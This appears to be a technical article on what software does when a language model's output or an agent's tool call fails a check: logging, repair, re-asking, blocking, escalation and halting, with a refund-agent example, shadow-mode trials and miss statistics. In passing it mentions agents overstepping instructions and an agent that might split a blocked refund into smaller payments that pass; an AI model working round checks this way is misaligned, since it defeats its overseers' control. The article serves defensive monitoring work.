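# What to do when a language model's output fails a check: log, repair, re-ask, escalate or halt

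## What can happen after an output check fails

An output check is a test that software runs on a language model's output before it reaches a person, a database or another program. Products usually call it a validator or a guardrail. Some checks are a few lines of code that, for instance, search for forbidden words or compare a number with a maximum. Others send the output to a second language model with a description of what to look for. Both kinds only determine whether the output passes. A separate setting, the response, controls what the system does when the output fails, and rejecting the output is only one of the options.

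If a check crashes or times out, the output neither passes nor fails. By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library treats a check that cannot run as one that found nothing, according to the library's *Quickstart*.

Verdicts can also be wrong. A violation is an output that breaks the rule behind the check, whatever the verdict. A miss is a violation that passes, and a false alarm is an acceptable output that fails. Only a fail verdict triggers a response, so misses get no response and false alarms get the same response as violations that the check catches.

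Developers mostly check three kinds of output: text answers, structured records and tool calls. An agent (a language model that works in a loop and can call outside programs, or tools) that handles refunds for an online shop produces all three. Its reply to the customer is a text answer. It enters the order number, amount and reason for the refund in a structured record, where every field has a type and often a permitted range. Then it proposes a tool call to pay the refund into an account. A check on the reply might look for insults or another customer's address, and a check on the record might compare the refund with what the customer paid. The check on the tool call comes last and can stop a mistaken payment before the money leaves the shop.

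A tool call needs its own check because the other checks don't reach it. Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models, can check the prompt going into a model and the answer coming out, but these checks don't cover the parameters an agent passes to a tool. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* fills this gap with a hook, a function that runs just before each tool call and can cancel it. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has a similar gap. Its output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

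### Seven responses, from mildest to most drastic

The mildest response is to log. The system records the failure and delivers the output unchanged.

In a repair, a program alters the output so that it passes, without calling the model again. It might replace a stray email address with a placeholder, or rewrite a date in the format the database expects. Filtering removes the failed part and delivers the rest. For example, a refund record might arrive without its malformed "reason" field, and any program that reads the record has to handle the missing field.

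A re-ask sends the job back to the model with a message about what failed. The new answer can fail too, so developers limit the number of attempts and use another response once the limit is reached. Blocking withholds one output or action while the run continues. For example, a customer sees a stock message, or an agent receives a notice that the system refused a payment and tries another approach. Escalation passes the decision to a person or a different model. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a tool call that needs approval pauses the run and produces a saved state, which the application can store and resume when the reviewer has decided. Halting ends the whole run, including parts of the job unrelated to the failure.

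This order is approximate. A repair barely interrupts the run, but it can show a customer text that the model didn't write and nobody has read.

Working systems combine several responses. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews tool calls that could do real harm. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the model and escalates to the user. If the agent is running without an interface, there is no user to ask, so the system terminates the process. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianAgentBench*, designed a similar sequence for tool calls, with corrective feedback up to a retry limit, then a permanent block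 and an alert to a person. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that agents need more options than allow and deny, and proposes six: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back.

### What three products call them

Vendors use different names for what happens after a failed check. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* defines eight actions for Guardrails AI, a Python library for checking model outputs. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three for Bedrock. OpenAI's *Guardrails* lists three results that a tool check in the OpenAI Agents SDK can return. These options correspond roughly as follows.

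| Response | Guardrails AI | AWS, Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI, Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | noop | detect | allow, if the check's own code records the problem |
| Repair | fix | mask (sensitive information only) | no equivalent |
| Filter | filter (structured records only) | no equivalent | no equivalent |
| Re-ask | reask; fix_reask, which tries a repair first | no equivalent | reject content, if the agent then tries again |
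| Block | refrain | block | reject content |
| Escalate | custom, if the developer writes the function | no equivalent | a separate approval setting on the tool |
| Halt | exception | no equivalent | throw exception |

"Reject content" appears twice because its effect depends on the agent. The SDK skips the tool call and returns a message to the agent, which may then propose a corrected call or give up. "Custom" could go in any row because it runs whatever function the developer supplies.

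Guardrails AI's "exception" action raises an error in the calling program, which halts only if nothing catches the error. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions for complicated applications because they let the developer handle different failures in different ways. Exception has been the default action since version 0.6.0, when it replaced noop, according to the library's *Migrating to 0.6.0*.

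### One bad output, eight actions

Guardrails AI illustrates the actions with a deliberately crude check that fails any text containing either of two bad words. When a text fails, the check also returns an error message and a replacement text with the bad words deleted. In the example, the model outputs "damn you!".

With noop, the library logs the failure, as it does before every action, and the user gets "damn you!" In a similar example from Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, noop returned a sentence containing a name and an email address unchanged, with a flag showing that validation had failed. An application that doesn't read the flag will treat the text as if it had never been checked.

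Fix gives the user "you!". Refrain returns nothing, and so does filter, because a single string has no other fields to keep. They differ only on a structured record, where filter drops the failed field and refrain withholds the whole record. Exception raises an error instead of returning text. Reask sends the error message to the model and asks for another answer, as many times as the developer allows. Fix_reask deletes "damn", rechecks the remaining text, and stops without calling the model because that text passes. The example leaves out custom, which would pass the failed text and the check's result to the developer's function and return that function's output, such as an apology.

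The sample code mistakenly deletes the bad words before it composes the error message, so the message would quote "you!" instead of the "damn you!" given in the accompanying explanation. A model that received this message would see a list of forbidden words next to a text that contains none of them. This would be a nuisance in a log, but it matters more in a re-ask, because the model has to work from that message.

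The check can also make two kinds of error. It compares exact lower-case strings, so it would miss "Damn you!" because of the capital letter. It would also wrongly flag a sentence about eternal damnation, and the fix would cut "damnation" to "ation". No choice of action corrects either error, though some make false alarms more visible than others.

Developers attach an action to each check, so different fields in the same record can be handled differently. In Guardrails AI's example of a fast-food order, the library repairs the quantity if it is not between 1 and 10. For a refund record, a developer could choose to repair a badly formatted date but raise an exception if the amount fails its check.

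### How timing limits the choice

Several of these responses work only if the system has not yet sent the output to the user. Chat products often stream text to the user piece by piece as the model generates it, and a program cannot repair a sentence the user has already read. According to Guardrails AI, noop and exception are its only built-in actions that work while streaming. An exception can cut the reply short, but the text already on the screen stays there.

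Repairing streamed output is difficult but possible. Elsewhere, Guardrails AI explains that validators can accumulate text before they run, but that this complicates fixes. Each validator needs a different amount of text, so the library can't pass one validator's repaired text to the next, as it can when it has the full answer.

Systems that stream output usually hold the text back briefly so that they can check it before the user sees it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which Bedrock buffers one or more chunks and scans them before sending them on, which adds some delay. Asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately and scans in the background. It can block later chunks after it finds a problem, but the user may already have seen the offending one, and masking is unavailable. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the same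 tradeoff. Streaming is off by default, so all checks finish before the user sees anything. If it is turned on, violating text may appear briefly.

Portkey, a service that relays requests between applications and models, favours speed even more. For streamed replies, it runs the output checks after the stream has finished and sends the verdict in an extra chunk at the end. The receiving application then has to decide whether to retry, switch models or show a warning. If nobody has written code for this, the failure is only logged, even if the team meant to configure a different response.

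Some tool calls need to be checked before they run. The OpenAI Agents SDK lets developers place checks before a tool runs, after it, or both. A check that runs afterwards can replace the tool's result with a rejection message, which is useful when a web search returns something the agent should not read. It cannot stop a payment, because the money has already been sent and the message changes only what the agent sees. The shop may be able to reverse the transfer, but that is a separate action that can fail.

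Running a check at the same time as the work it guards causes a similar problem. By default, the SDK starts its checks on user input alongside the model, which saves time, but OpenAI warns that the model may have used tokens or run tools before a check triggers. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* calls this default optimistic execution. Developers can make the model wait for these input checks instead. The SDK's tool checks also cover only the functions that developers define themselves, not its built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and applying patches to files.

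### The refund agent in numbers

The same OpenAI guide recommends human oversight of actions such as large refunds and payments until a team has confidence in its agent. It also suggests rating each tool by factors such as how reversible its effects are and how much money is at stake. The refund agent is high-risk on both measures, so it is a good test of the responses.

Suppose a language model handles 10,000 refunds a day, and each refund record and its payment call together count as one output. Suppose also that 2% of these outputs are violations, for example because the amount is wrong or the customer has no claim. If the check catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of good outputs, then each day it catches 180 of the 200 violations and misses 20. It also flags 98 of the 9,800 good outputs.

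That makes 278 fail verdicts a day, and about 35% of them are false alarms. If the shop only logs failures, all 200 bad refunds go out, 180 of them logged. If it blocks them, 20 bad refunds go out and 98 customers with valid claims do not get their money. If it escalates them, the staff have 278 cases a day to read. The 20 misses go out under all of these policies because they passed the check.

These rates are assumptions, but they are not far from what developers have measured on agents' tool calls. Anthropic reported false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' coding agents, and misses on 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In a larger test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 937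 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Naik and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 0.5% for their own tool-call checks. So the assumed 90% catch rate looks realistic or slightly too high, and the assumed 1% false alarm rate looks slightly too high, though none of these measurements comes from a refund desk. With Anthropic's 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarm rate, the shop would catch 166 violations, miss 34 and raise 39 false alarms.

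The violation rate matters at least as much as the quality of the check. If a better model cut that rate from 2% to 0.2%, the same check would catch 18 violations a day and still raise about 100 false alarms. A shop that blocked every refund that failed the check would then hold up roughly five good refunds for each bad one it stopped.

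## Log-only and shadow modes

In log-only mode, a check runs on live outputs and the system records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. Suppose the refund agent proposes a payment larger than the order. The payment fails the check but still goes out, and the system logs the payment details, the reason for the failure and the response it would otherwise have triggered, such as a block.

Developers mostly use this mode as a trial. Before a shop starts blocking refunds, it can find out how many the check would block and how many of those are good refunds. Violations still go through during the trial, so at the rates assumed earlier, the shop would pay out 2,520 bad refunds over two weeks that the check had flagged.

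### How three products do it

Amazon Bedrock has had a detect mode since April 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) presented it as a way to preview what a policy would do. The developer sets a filter's action to "none", and Bedrock lists what the filter detects in a trace, a record attached to the response. In an example from AWS, a violence filter is set to high strength, so it would block even text flagged with low confidence. The trace shows one such detection and no action. A developer who doesn't want to block such text can lower the strength and try again. The trace is optional, as AWS's *Test your guardrail* shows, so a team in detect mode should make sure it is on.

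The data platform Databricks offers a similar log mode for the checks in its AI gateway, which use a second language model as the evaluator. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, if the evaluator fails, times out or returns something unreadable, an enforced check blocks the output, but a check in log mode silently lets it through. A trial can therefore understate how much enforcement will block. If the evaluator failed on 1% of the shop's outputs, enforcement would hold up another 100 refunds a day, about as many as the false alarms do, and the trial would record none of them as fail verdicts. The team can find these cases by counting errors and timeouts in the table where Databricks can store every call to the evaluator.

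Fairvisor limits request rates and spending, so whether a request exceeds a limit depends on the requests before it. Fairvisor's *Shadow Mode* describes separate counters for policies on trial, so that testing a new limit doesn't use up the allowance under the existing one. When a request exceeds the trial limit, the log records the action as "allow", sets a field called "would_reject" to true and keeps the original reason for rejection. The trial counts don't carry over to enforcement, so if the shop began enforcing a daily refund limit at noon, the morning's refunds wouldn't count toward it.

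In other systems, a new rule can start blocking at once. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), for example, describes a company gateway where a rule enabled while enforcement is on applies to all usage so far in the current period.

### Log-only, shadow mode and copied traffic

Vendors use "log-only" and "shadow" almost interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them by whether another check is already enforced. In log-only mode, the system records a check's verdicts without acting on them. In shadow mode, a candidate check runs on the same outputs as an enforced one so the team can see what the candidate would change.

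AWS's AgentCore, a service for running agents, offers both under the name LOG_ONLY. A developer can apply the setting to a whole set of policies or to one policy while the others stay in force. For a single policy, *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes counting how often the policy matched and how often it would have changed the decision, which AWS calls a flip. Suppose the shop already blocks refunds above $500 and is trying out a rule against paying into newly added accounts. A $700 refund to a new account matches the new rule but isn't a flip, because the existing rule blocks it anyway. A $200 refund to a new account matches the new rule and is a flip, because the existing rule doesn't block it.

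AgentCore compares each candidate with the active policies but not with other candidates. If two candidates would both stop the $200 refund, AgentCore records a flip for each, so adding their counts overstates the effect of enforcing both. AWS calls flips the key signal for promotion and says a sustained zero means the policy won't block current traffic, but a rule that can't catch anything would also produce a sustained zero.

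A team can also use copied traffic to test a new model. It sends live requests to the second model as well and hides that model's answers from users, so the test concerns the outputs rather than the check. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) used this kind of trial for new versions of agent capabilities. In each experimental run, the trial exposed on average 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retries that sandbox tests had missed. The refund agent would need simulated tools for such a trial, because a copied request could otherwise pay the customer twice. Comparing two models is also harder than comparing two checks on the same refund record, because the models may write different records.

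### What the alarms show

In the log, 278 of 10,000 outputs have a fail verdict, so the alarm rate is 2.8%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports the alarm rate of a system that detects attempts to get around a model's safety training. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, compared with 0.38% reported for an earlier system.

An alarm rate predicts the workload but doesn't measure accuracy, since a check that failed 2.8% of refunds at random would have the same rate as a good one. Disagreements between two checks don't measure accuracy either. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes the checks that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, warns that block rates and disagreements only identify cases to investigate. Someone has to label the cases before the team can calculate an error rate.

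If the shop's staff label all 278 alarms from one day, they find 180 real violations, or 65%. This estimate of the long-run share has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 278), or about 6 percentage points. To halve the margin, staff would have to label four times as many alarms.

The formula assumes that the alarms are independent, but they often aren't. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tested a check that looks for internal errors disguised as plausible content in an agent system's reports. On its first live run, a rule against repeated filler text wrongly flagged star ratings, a field that about ten sources shared. The error would have recurred every day, but Wu fixed it that same day, while the check was still in shadow mode. A team with a similar bug could label hundreds of alarms and learn about only one mistake, so it should group alarms by cause and spread the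 labelling over several days.

Some checks return a score, and logging it lets a team compare thresholds without rerunning the check. AWS suggests collecting scores over days or weeks, then labelling samples from the top, middle and bottom of the range. Its example starts with a threshold of 0.7 but samples from 0.4–0.7 and 0.8–1.0. A team should also label some outputs that score between 0.7 and 0.8, because a slightly higher threshold would let them through.

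### Finding the misses

The staff can label every alarm and still learn nothing about the 20 bad refunds that passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study filters that select items for review, such as document searches in legal cases. They prove that labels on the selected items alone cannot put a useful upper limit on what the filter left out. Here, the labels on the 278 alarms could be the same whether none of the passed refunds were bad or all of them were.

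The shop therefore has to read some of the 9,722 refunds that passed. About 0.2% of them are misses, so the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is roughly 0.998 to the power *n*. Staff must read roughly 1,500 refunds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, which would take 50 hours at two minutes each. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that, for any procedure, the number of labels needed grows with the number of passed items divided by the number of misses the audit must rule out. If the check missed half as many refunds, staff would have to read about twice as many.

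Finding one miss is also much easier than estimating how many there are. A sample of 1,500 would contain about three, which is statistically compatible with anything from 4 to 57 misses a day. Since the check caught 180 violations, its catch rate could be anywhere from 76% to 98%. If the staff found no misses in the sample, they could conclude with 95% confidence that there were fewer than about 20 a day.

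Reviewers' mistakes matter more when misses are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and a labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the recorded violations will be false. Similarly, if the refund reviewers recognise 90% of misses and wrongly reject 0.2% of good refunds, they will report about 37 misses a day instead of the true 20. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction, which subtracts the labeller's false alarm rate from the measured rate and divides the result by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. Here it brings the estimate back to 20, but only if the shop has measured its reviewers' error rates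 accurately.

Uniform random sampling is inefficient when a team has some idea of where the misses are. Pinterest's system samples content with many views and high risk scores more often, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) combines such weighting with separate samples from different groups to get more precise estimates from the same number of labels. If 15 of the shop's 20 misses were among the tenth of passed refunds closest to the threshold, staff would need to read only about 190 of that group for a 95% chance of finding one. They would still have to sample the rest, because otherwise they would never find a miss that the check scored as perfectly safe.

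### What would have happened after a block

In log-only mode, the flagged payment succeeds and the agent moves on, so the log doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a block. It might have corrected the amount, split the refund into two smaller payments that pass, or given up. The log's later entries may also differ from what would have happened if the system had blocked the payment. Blocking could have ended a run with three fail verdicts after the first one, or led to five more attempts in a run with only one.

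*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared no monitoring, silent logging and enforcement on agents from six models that received requests for data they should not access. Silent logging made no detectable difference to how many runs included a forbidden tool call, as one would expect, since the agents couldn't see the logging. Enforcement made no detectable difference to that number either, partly because an agent could detect enforcement only when a call was refused, and by then the run already counted as including a forbidden call. With neutral instructions, however, enforcement cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

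A team can investigate the missing outcomes by replaying logged runs in a test environment. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, creates branches that share the same history and saved environment up to a chosen decision. The branches differ only in the intervention from that point on, such as a block instead of a request for approval. Because a language model can respond differently each time, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures a distribution of outcomes for each change. The shop could take 50 flagged payments, replay each one ten times with the payment refused, and count how often the agent then paid the right amount. A replay can't reproduce how a real customer would have reacted, so the team can answer some questions only through limited enforcement.

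### Moving to enforcement

A team should write down its criteria for enforcement before it looks at the trial data, because the people who decide whether a check is ready are often those who built it. Wu set three conditions:

- no recurring false alarm remains unfixed;
- the check has made at least one confirmed catch, or has completed the trial without any alarms;
- it costs almost nothing to run on days without alarms.

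The check then went 26 days without an alarm and met all three. It also raised no alarms in the 12 days of enforcement that Wu analysed, so Wu reported the share of true alarms as undefined rather than 100%. In offline tests, the check's fixed rules had caught all six known failures and none of four new kinds. The lack of alarms could therefore mean either that nothing went wrong or that the check missed failures. Accepting a trial without alarms was reasonable for a check that alerts a person and affects quality scores, but a shop that plans to block payments should ask for confirmed catches.

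The refund desk might require that at least 60% of alarms are true, even at the lower end of the margin of error. One day's labels give 65% plus or minus 6 points, so the lower end is 59% and the check fails. With two days of similar results, the margin shrinks to 4 points and the check passes. The shop has to choose the number of days in advance, since a team that keeps labelling until the result looks good will eventually approve some bad checks. It also needs limits on misses and evaluator errors. If it changes the model during the trial, it should start again, because the share of true alarms depends on how often the model makes mistakes.

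Enforcement can then begin with part of the traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts passive shadow mode with active A/B testing, which sends some real cases through the new policy. If the shop enforced the check on a random 10% of refunds, it would block about 28 a day, including 10 good ones, and it could see what agents and customers do next. Uber likewise follows shadow mode with a limited enforcing rollout, and Pal and colleagues require human review before each activation. TrueFoundry, which makes an AI gateway, instead recommends logging violations first, then blocking them but letting outputs through when the check itself fails, and finally blocking in both cases.

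The switch from log-only mode to enforcement needs its own test. Before enforcement began, Wu found that the program never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so changing the setting would have had no effect. The check's automated tests had also been adding invented failures to the production log for about two months. After Wu fixed both problems, the first day's reports listed the verdicts as affecting the quality scores, but the system was adding the verdicts too late to change them. A shop can catch this kind of fault by submitting a test refund that should fail the check and confirming that no money moves.

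Finally, the team needs to be able to roll back quickly. In AgentCore, a developer can return an active policy to LOG_ONLY by changing one field, and the policy continues to collect data. Uber keeps a fixed copy of the previous policy that it can restore. Fairvisor can put every policy into shadow mode during an incident and requires an expiry time, after which enforcement resumes automatically. Without an expiry time, a team could easily forget to turn the checks back on.

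### When to keep logging permanently

Permanent logging makes sense when individual failures do little harm and the team can act on the overall pattern. The shop might check whether its replies sound curt. Blocking a curt reply would leave the customer with no answer, but a weekly count could show that the agent's instructions need work. Permanent logging can also suit a check whose results are too unreliable to act on individually. Some products offer only logging for certain checks. In Redpanda's *Guardrail Policy Reference*, for example, the policy that tests outputs against formal logical rules only records its findings.

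A check can also look log-only when it isn't. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that only returns scores, but the application can use those scores to block, redact or warn.

Logging is also useful for measurement, even where an enforced check exists. Pinterest has run its daily estimates for over a year, separately from the models that enforce its rules, and alerts a named owner when a weekly change is too large to be noise. Permanent logs create a privacy risk, because a check for leaked addresses can store a second copy of every address it finds. Pal and colleagues keep raw text out of routine metrics, restrict access to the samples they retain and delete them after a fixed period.

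Permanent log-only mode would be a poor choice for the refund payment itself, because the shop would still have to recover the money from every bad payment it logged.

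## Repairing or trimming an output by program

Repairs and filters don't need another call to the model, so they usually add little time or expense. But the program that makes the change has only the rule to work from. It can make a refund record valid without any information about how much the shop owes the customer, so the amount in the repaired record may still be wrong.

### Mending broken JSON

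Models usually write structured records in JSON, a text format that marks fields and values with quotation marks, commas and brackets. One missing bracket stops an ordinary parser from reading the record. The Python library json_repair tries the ordinary parser first. If that fails, it closes open brackets, adds missing quotation marks, and removes stray commas, comments and surrounding prose. These changes usually preserve every name and value in the record.

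A record that breaks off partway is harder to repair. Suppose the refund agent reaches its length limit after writing the "12" of 129.99. Closing the bracket produces a valid record for a $12 refund, and nothing shows whether the number was complete. The library has a strict mode that raises an error on ambiguous input, such as a record with the same field twice. If the two copies hold different amounts, any repair has to discard one of them.

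json_repair can also follow a schema, which is a description of the fields a record should have. In its "salvage" mode, it can fill a missing required field with the first value on the list of permitted ones. The documentation calls this a safe value, but it is safe only in the sense that it passes. If the permitted reasons for a refund were "damaged", "late" and "other", a record without a reason could become a report of damaged goods.

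Models also often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers used to display text as code. Removing the fence loses no data, but the record inside may have other problems. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, collected 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models to answer questions in a prescribed format. Of the 1,126 attempts that failed the check, 681 had a fence. After Verma removed the fences, 327 of the 681 (48%) passed. The other 354 had a second violation, usually a text that exceeded its length limit. The repair worked better for some models than for others, with 90% of the fenced outputs passing for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

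### Converting types

Pydantic, a Python library for validating records, converts values by default. For example, it turns the text "2.72" into the number 2.72. The *Conversion Table* in its documentation shows that a true-or-false field accepts "yes", "on" and 1. The documentation warns that conversion can lose information, and the library offers a strict mode that converts nothing.

Most of these values can sensibly be converted in only one way, but some are less clear. An order number of "00417" loses its zeros when it becomes an integer, and it may then match no order in the shop's database. A date of "03/04/2026" could be in March or April, so a program that rewrites it in a standard format may get the month wrong.

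These conversions are easy to overlook because they happen inside the check, and the record then passes, so there is no failure to log. By default, Pydantic also ignores any field that isn't in the schema. If the model adds a currency field with the value "CAD" to a refund record and the schema has no such field, the shop may pay the refund in the wrong currency.

### Masking personal data

In an example from Guardrails AI, a repair replaces a person's name with the placeholder PERSON and an email address with EMAIL_ADDRESS. This masking adds very little invented content, because the placeholder shows that something is missing and what kind of thing it was.

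Masking personal details can still remove information that the reader needs. If a reply explains that John Doe signed for Jane Roe's parcel, masking replaces both names with the same placeholder, and the customer can't tell who has the parcel. The program could also mask the shop's own returns address by mistake, so the customer wouldn't know where to send a return.

Databricks uses a language model to replace personal data and return the whole text. The model could also change other words, and rewriting by a second model can make an answer less useful.

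### Forcing a number into a range

Clamping replaces a number outside the permitted range with the nearest one inside it. In the fast-food example from Guardrails AI, the permitted quantity is 1 to 10. Suppose a customer asks for "some fries" and the model writes 0 because the customer gave no number. Clamping changes the 0 to 1, and the kitchen receives a valid order for one portion. An order for 12 burgers becomes an order for 10. Neither repaired record shows that there was a problem.

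The same repair would be expensive at the refund desk. Suppose the refund limit is $500 and the model misplaces a decimal point, turning a $70 refund into $700. Clamping the amount to the limit pays the customer $500, which is $430 too much. If the shop did owe $700, clamping underpays the customer by $200.

Clamping works better when the limit is a fact about the world. *GutenOCR* (2026), which describes a system that reads text from document images, clips the coordinates of each text box to the edges of the image. A box that extends past the edge loses only an area that can't contain text.

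When the right number is unknown, leaving the field empty is safer than filling it with a guess and a warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned plausible but wrong values. When the value came with a warning, 70.1% of the agents' answers were still wrong. A short prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, and withholding the value cut it to 1.7%. The improvement came from agents declining to answer, so someone still had to find the right value. The wrong values in this test came from tools rather than repairs, but a repair that guesses a number and adds a note poses much the same risk.

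### Deleting sentences and fields

Guardrails AI also has a check that removes sentences it estimates to be hallucinated (made up by the model). Unlike a mask, a deletion leaves no trace in the text. Suppose one sentence of a reply says customers can return any item within 30 days, and the next says gift cards are an exception. If the check wrongly removes the second sentence, the remaining text reads well but misleads anyone who bought a gift card.

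Filtering a record has a similar problem, because a missing field can have its own meaning. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial service for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service returned 28,417 results when the range was formatted correctly, with a comma. When a hyphen replaced the comma, it returned 160,884 results, the same number as a search with no range, and reported no error. A filter that drops a malformed field from a tool call could have the same effect. If the shop's payment tool treated a missing amount as a full refund, dropping a malformed amount would turn a partial refund into a full one.

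json_repair's salvage mode can drop whole items from a list. Its documentation gives the example of a list of scores in which one score is "N/A" instead of a number. The remaining list is valid, but a program that averages it has no sign that an item is missing.

A repair can also delete the wrong thing. *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repairing a database of linked facts, and distinguished valid repairs, which remove the violation, from correct ones, which restore the true facts. In one set-up, phi4 produced a valid repair for every violation, but none were correct. In 98.8% of cases it wrongly deleted the link recording that a person takes a medication. A fixed program that always deletes the same kind of link could make this mistake just as consistently.

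### Soundness and transparency

Computer scientists studied this kind of intervention long before language models. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it if it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor, which has no information about future steps, can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that no later step can put right once broken. For example, "Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property, but "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not, because the answer could always still come.

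Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated the monitor as an editor of the program's actions. They described four kinds:

- a truncation automaton can only stop the program, like Schneider's monitors;
- a suppression automaton can also drop individual actions;
- an insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions;
- an edit automaton can do all of these.

In these terms, a filter suppresses part of an output, while clamping suppresses one value and inserts another.

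Ligatti and colleagues require two things of any monitor. They define both for sequences of actions, but the definitions also work for a single output. Let *x* be the model's output and *E(x)* the output that the monitor releases.

- **Soundness:** *E(x)* obeys the rule for every *x*.
- **Transparency:** if *x* already obeys the rule, *E(x)* has the same meaning as *x*.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that never releases anything is sound. Transparency rules out such a monitor but allows changes that don't affect the meaning, such as removing a duplicate action.

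That allowance makes editing useful. If the monitor has to release each acceptable action before it examines the next one, and the program can attempt any sequence of actions, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. Streaming limits text repairs in a similar way. A monitor that can hold actions back, or replace them with equivalent ones, can enforce more. For example, if a program must use an authenticated login, a suppression automaton can drop an unauthenticated login and wait. If the program then logs in properly, the dropped action was unnecessary. Filtering a field is safe for the same reason when the rest of the system doesn't need the field.

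Insertion is harder to justify for records. Ligatti and colleagues use the example of a cable car whose passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. When someone boards without showing a ticket, an insertion automaton adds the action of showing one to the driver. If the passenger shows a ticket later, the extra action is redundant. The inserted action really takes place in the formal model, but a value inserted into a record is only a claim about what happened. Filling in a quantity of 1 doesn't mean the customer wanted one portion of fries. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor may be unable to produce some data, such as passwords. It also can't determine how many portions the customer wanted.

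The theory assumes that the monitor can recognise every violation. In practice, a missed violation breaks soundness, and a false alarm can break transparency. The table shows how each repair performs against its own narrow rule.

| Repair | How the result can still break the rule | How it can change a good output |
|---|---|---|
| Mending JSON | It shouldn't, if the rule is only that the record parses | json_repair may alter valid JSON if the developer skips the ordinary parser |
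| Converting types | It can't, if the rule concerns only the type | It doesn't, if the value already has the right type |
| Masking | The detector misses a name | It hides an address that the customer needs |
| Clamping | It can't, if the rule concerns only the range | It doesn't, if the number is already in range |
| Deleting a sentence | The check misses another false sentence | It removes a true sentence |
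| Dropping a field | The record now lacks a required field | It removes an unusual but correct value |

Clamping and type conversion satisfy both soundness and transparency, yet both can produce false records, because neither principle requires a corrected output to be true. Soundness requires only that the corrected output obey the rule, and transparency concerns only outputs that already obeyed it. Clamping would be unsound under a rule that the quantity must match what the customer ordered, but a program that could check this rule would already have the right quantity.

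### Checking again after a repair

Guardrails AI's bad-word example shows why fix_reask checks the text again after a repair. The repair goes through the text once for each forbidden word, so deleting the "damn" in the middle of "dadamnmn" would leave "damn". The fix action would return this text, but fix_reask would detect the word and ask the model for another answer.

*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) uses a similar order for tool calls. A program checks the arguments against the schema and tries a local repair that takes little compute, then calls a model if that fails. A fixed budget limits the attempts.

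Repairing first can also improve the retry message. In Verma's experiment, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages reported only that the JSON was unreadable, although the record inside the fence broke another rule. Removing the fence before composing the message would have revealed the second violation. Verma didn't test whether this would reduce the number of retries.

The second check needs to cover more than the rule that prompted the repair. A clamped number always passes the range check, but comparing the refund with the order in the shop's database would catch the $500 payment on a $70 order. The sequence of checks also matters. Databricks masks text after its blocking checks, so those checks are never run on the masked text.

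### Why a repaired output can count as a success

In its personal-data example, Guardrails AI reports that validation passed when it masks the name and email address, but reports a failure for the same sentence when the action is noop. The result therefore applies to the text the library returns, which may differ from what the model wrote.

This suits a program that only needs to know whether it can use the text. It would mislead a shop that counted failures to measure how often its agent leaks addresses, because every successful mask would count as a pass. The library's result also contains the model's raw output, so the shop can compare it with the masked text and count the differences.

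Databricks' usage records are similarly ambiguous because they give masked requests the same status code, 200, as requests that passed untouched. If the team has turned on logging for the evaluator, it can find the masked requests in that log, where each reply shows whether the evaluator flagged the text.

### How often repaired outputs are right

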